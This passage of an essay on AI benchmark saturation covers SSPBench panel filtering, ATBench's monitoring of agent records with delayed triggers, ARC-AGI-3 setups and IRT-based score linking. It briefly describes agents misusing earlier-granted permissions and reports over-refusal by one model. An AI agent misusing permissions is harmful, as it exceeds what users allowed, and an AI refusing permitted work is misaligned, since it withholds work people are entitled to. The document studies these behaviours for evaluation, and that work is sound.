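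Luck adds to the problem. If a panel of five equally safe models each answer any given prompt 5% of the time, then on about 23% of the prompts some models will answer and others will refuse, purely by chance. On those prompts, the panel's failure rate would be 22% in the run that QCRI used for filtering, but it would fall to 5% if the same models took them again. Panel models therefore need a fresh run before anyone publishes their scores.

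A benchmark maker can correct the failure rates by also testing each new model on a random sample of the deleted prompts. If the sample has 100 of the 950 deleted prompts, model D should fail two on average. Each sampled prompt represents 9.5 deleted ones, so adding model D's one failure on the kept prompts gives an estimate of 2 × 9.5 + 1 = 20 failures in 1,000. This method gives the right answer on average, but the estimate from any one sample would be rough.

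SSPBench's filter favours prompts that make the ranking more decisive, even when they do so because a judge repeatedly misgrades one model's style. The benchmark also counts every refusal as safe and contains only harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

### Difficulty built into the item

A designer can also decide in advance what should make an item hard. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that monitor AI agents. It has 1,000 synthetic records of agents using tools, and a model has to label each one safe or unsafe, as in R-Judge.

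Some records contain a delayed trigger. An early event looks harmless, such as the agent receiving a permission, but several steps later the agent misuses it. In the safe version, the agent has the same permission but checks or refuses at the critical moment. A monitor that reads only the last few steps should miss the connection.

| Model | All records | Unsafe records | Long records with delayed triggers |
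|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.7% | 84.6% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.5% | 71.3% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 66.8% | 68.5% | 72% |
| QwQ 32B | 57.7% | 17.6% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 45.9% | 20.7% | 6% |

Delayed triggers made the records harder only for the two small models. The three large models did better on records with delayed triggers than on unsafe records in general. So a feature that a designer expects to be difficult may separate strong models from weak ones without making the items any harder for the strong ones.

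Even GPT-5.4's lead in the last column is doubtful. Qwen3-Guard, which labels almost everything safe, scored 0% on those records, so they appear to be all unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would then score 100%. GPT-5.4 is more inclined than Gemini 3.1 Pro to call a record unsafe, and it is slightly less accurate on the full benchmark. To test whether a monitor recognizes delayed triggers, the subset would also need safe versions of these records.

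Strong models can score well below the maximum on a benchmark and still be hard to tell apart, as ATBench shows. GPT-5.2 scored 90.8% on R-Judge but only 69.0% on ATBench. The three most accurate models on ATBench, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, all scored between 73.7% and 76.4%, too close for 1,000 records to rank them reliably.

Li, Luo and colleagues also asked the models where the risk in each unsafe record came from. This harder question about the same records separated the models more. GPT-5.4 was right 33.6% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.8%, while a small model trained for this kind of work reached 46.8%. Three people agreed with the official labels 84.7% of the time, so careful readers can usually find the answer. They agreed only 67.3% of the time on how the agent had failed, which suggests that overlapping categories account for part of the models' poor results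 there (16.5% at best).

Questions that ask for more detail than safe or unsafe take more work to check. Five reviewers read all 1,000 records and corrected only five of the safe-or-unsafe labels, but they made 165 corrections to the detailed labels.

ATBench measures how well models judge agents' behaviour. In tests of models' own behaviour, designing items to be difficult has had mixed results. Anthropic's disguised harmful requests barely lowered any model's score, but its harmless requests that looked suspicious showed that Sonnet 4.5 refused too often.

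### Tasks that people solve and models do not

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to discover the controls, rules and goal by experimenting. The foundation invited ten members of the public to play each game and kept only games that at least two of them finished (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). These people had no more information than the models get. If no model finishes a game, a fault in the game is therefore unlikely to be the reason, whereas many unsolved coding tasks may be faulty.

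A model scores higher if it completes a level in fewer actions. If a typical successful person needs h actions and the model needs a, the model scores (h/a)² on that level, capped slightly above 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%. The program stops the model once it has taken five times as many actions as a person, at which point it could earn only 4%. Later levels count for more than early ones.

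When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. If every game had five levels, a score of 0.5% would be equivalent to finishing only the introductory level, at human speed, in about four of the 55 games used for these scores. Differences this small are barely enough to rank the models. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats scores below 5% on the previous version of the test as generally not meaningful. ARC-AGI-3's makers were counting on later models to do better.

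Those models arrived within months. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

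*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives later scores on the standard setup, and the table compares them with scores on the adapted setups. Fable 5.2's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's results page, which does not label the setup, but the setup must be an adapted one.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
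| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard setup still separates these models widely, but the adapted one hardly does. The leading model also changes, from Fable 5.2 in the standard setup to GPT-6.2 Astra in the adapted one.

ARC Prize defends the standard setup as the only like-for-like comparison between companies, and argues that a truly general system should cope with it. OpenAI objects, in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, that its models learn during training to keep their reasoning and do so in its products. Both have a point, but the wide spread in scores on the standard setup partly reflects how well models take notes. Testers can keep scores on almost any benchmark below the ceiling by taking away something that models normally have. The scores then show how models perform without it, which may not be how people use them.

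Changing the setup also makes it hard to measure progress over time. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different setups. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

Other software had produced similar jumps earlier. According to the foundation's paper, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% in one game with a setup that researchers had built by hand, but stayed at 0% in another game with the same setup. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues got existing models to 99% on the 25 public games by having them write each game's rules as a program (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The public games are easier than the rest, and the researchers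 reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better score.

ARC Prize has listed results for 15 models or model families released since September. Six scored above 95%, six below 6%, and three in between. Some of that gap may come from differences in setup, but the benchmark now mostly sorts models into two groups and does little to rank them within each. By December, even a modest system could do well with enough preparation. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using an open model run offline on a single graphics card.

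Each version of the test has stayed hard for less time than the one before. The first lasted from 2019 to 2024, and ten models on ARC Prize's page now tie at 98.5% on it. Scores on the second rose from 3% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. Scores on the third reached 62.7% in about six months, or 99.9% with the more favorable setup. Keeping 110 of its 135 games private did not prevent this rise, which is consistent with the finding that private test sets saturate about as fast as public ones. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027.

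Testing games on people was much cheaper than running models. ARC Prize puts the cost at about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. Ten attempts at each of the 135 games would cost roughly $17,000, compared with $26,000 for GPT-6 Astra's best run on the standard setup. The $17,000 estimate excludes games that failed the human test and the game designers' wages.

### Replacing the items regularly

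If every set of items eventually stops separating models, a benchmark maker can plan to replace them. Dynabench, a platform that Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020, replaced items in rounds. People wrote items meant to fool a current model, other people checked that the items were sound, and researchers trained a better model for people to try to fool in the next round. One of its first four tasks was detecting hate speech, so the method has been used for safety as well as general language ability.

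Items that people write to fool one model have a stronger form of the bias found in items filtered against a panel. Writers keep only the items that the target model fails, so it scores 0% even if it handles 99% of ordinary text correctly. Other models score higher just because nobody was trying to fool them. A fair comparison needs items written against several models, or against none of the ranked models.

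QCRI periodically regenerates SSPBench, a safety benchmark, and evaluates each model on the latest edition. That makes memorized answers less useful, but two models tested six months apart may have been tested on different prompts. If QCRI also updated its panel each time, every edition would consist of prompts on which the newest models differ. The average score could then stay at 60% for years while models became much safer.

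Anthropic avoids part of this problem by also running older models on its updated refusal tests, but scores from different system cards still can't be compared.

### Putting old and new tests on one scale

Educational testers link editions of an exam by reusing some items. Each new fit can place the zero point of its scale anywhere, and the shared items show how far it has moved. If three shared items had difficulties of 0, 1 and 2 in the old edition and have difficulties of −2, −1 and 0 in the new one, values on the new scale are two units lower. A model with θ = 1 on the new scale therefore has θ = 3 on the old one.

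The unit may have changed as well as the zero point. Testers then convert with

θ_old = Aθ_new + B

where A is the standard deviation of the shared items' old difficulties divided by that of their new ones, and B is the old mean minus A times the new mean. In the example, A is 1 and B is 2.

Shared items have to stay secret and within the models' range. If they leaked into training data and became one unit easier as a result, B would rise to 3, and every new model would look one unit better than it is. If all new models pass a shared item, its difficulty in the new edition can't be measured, so it can't link the two editions.

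If two benchmarks have no items in common, a model that has taken both can still put them on the same scale. Suppose that both benchmarks have a discrimination of 1 and the old one has a difficulty of 0. Model X scores 90% on the old benchmark, which puts its ability at ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. It scores 30% on the new one, so the new benchmark's difficulty must be about 3.0. Model Y takes only the new benchmark and scores 60%. Its ability is therefore about 3.45, and it should score about 97% on the old benchmark.

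The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. It treats a whole benchmark much as IRT treats an item:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise. Hardly any model has been tested on every benchmark, but the sets they have been tested on overlap enough for a single fit to estimate all the values together. Epoch sets the zero point and the unit by giving two reference models fixed values. The index can therefore keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate, as long as harder ones replace them in time.

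The links are weak when scores are near a benchmark's floor or ceiling. If model X had scored 98% on the old benchmark, its ability would be 3.9, and at 99% it would be 4.6. That one percentage point, which could come from a few grading errors, would shift the new benchmark and every model on it by 0.7 units. Scores near the floor caused the same problem for ARC-AGI-3. In March, no leading model scored high enough on it to link it to ARC-AGI-2. A new benchmark should include some items that the previous generation of models can pass.

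A single number also makes sense only if all the benchmarks measure roughly one thing. That is approximately true of general capability, since models that do well in mathematics tend to do well in coding too. Assuming it for safety would be a mistake, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected a single safety trait. A linked safety scale would have to cover one behaviour at a time.

### Cost, lifespan and use on safety

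| Method | Main cost | How long it helps | Comparison over time | Use on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | Writing and checking detailed criteria | Until models earn most of the credit | Good if the criteria stay fixed | Refusal tests whose judges give intermediate grades |
| Repeated runs | Computing | Until every run succeeds | Good if the number of runs stays fixed | NESSiE's nine runs per prompt |
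| Panel filtering | Running many candidates on several models | Probably about one generation of models | Poor without links | SSPBench |
| Built-in difficulty | Design and human checks of the labels | Until models master that difficulty | Good while the items stay fixed | ATBench (judging agents) and Anthropic's disguised requests |
| Tasks that people solve | Design and paid testers | About six months for ARC-AGI-3 | Good only within one setup | None here; ARC-AGI-3 tests capability |
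| Regular replacement | New items for every edition | As long as someone pays for it | Poor without links | SSPBench and Anthropic's refusal tests |
| Linking scales | Rerunning old models or keeping old items secret | As long as old and new tests overlap | This is its purpose | None here; Epoch's index covers capability |

Partial credit is the easiest method to try first on refusal tests, because the judges in HELM already give intermediate grades, which Spagliardi and colleagues discarded. It helps only if those grades are reliable, and it can't separate models whose replies are all plain refusals.

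For tests that developers repeat with every release, I would combine replacing prompts with both kinds of link. A developer could replace most of the prompts, keep a secret set of old ones that current models still sometimes fail, and run two or three older models on every edition. The older models don't need to be good, but they have to remain available, and companies regularly retire them.
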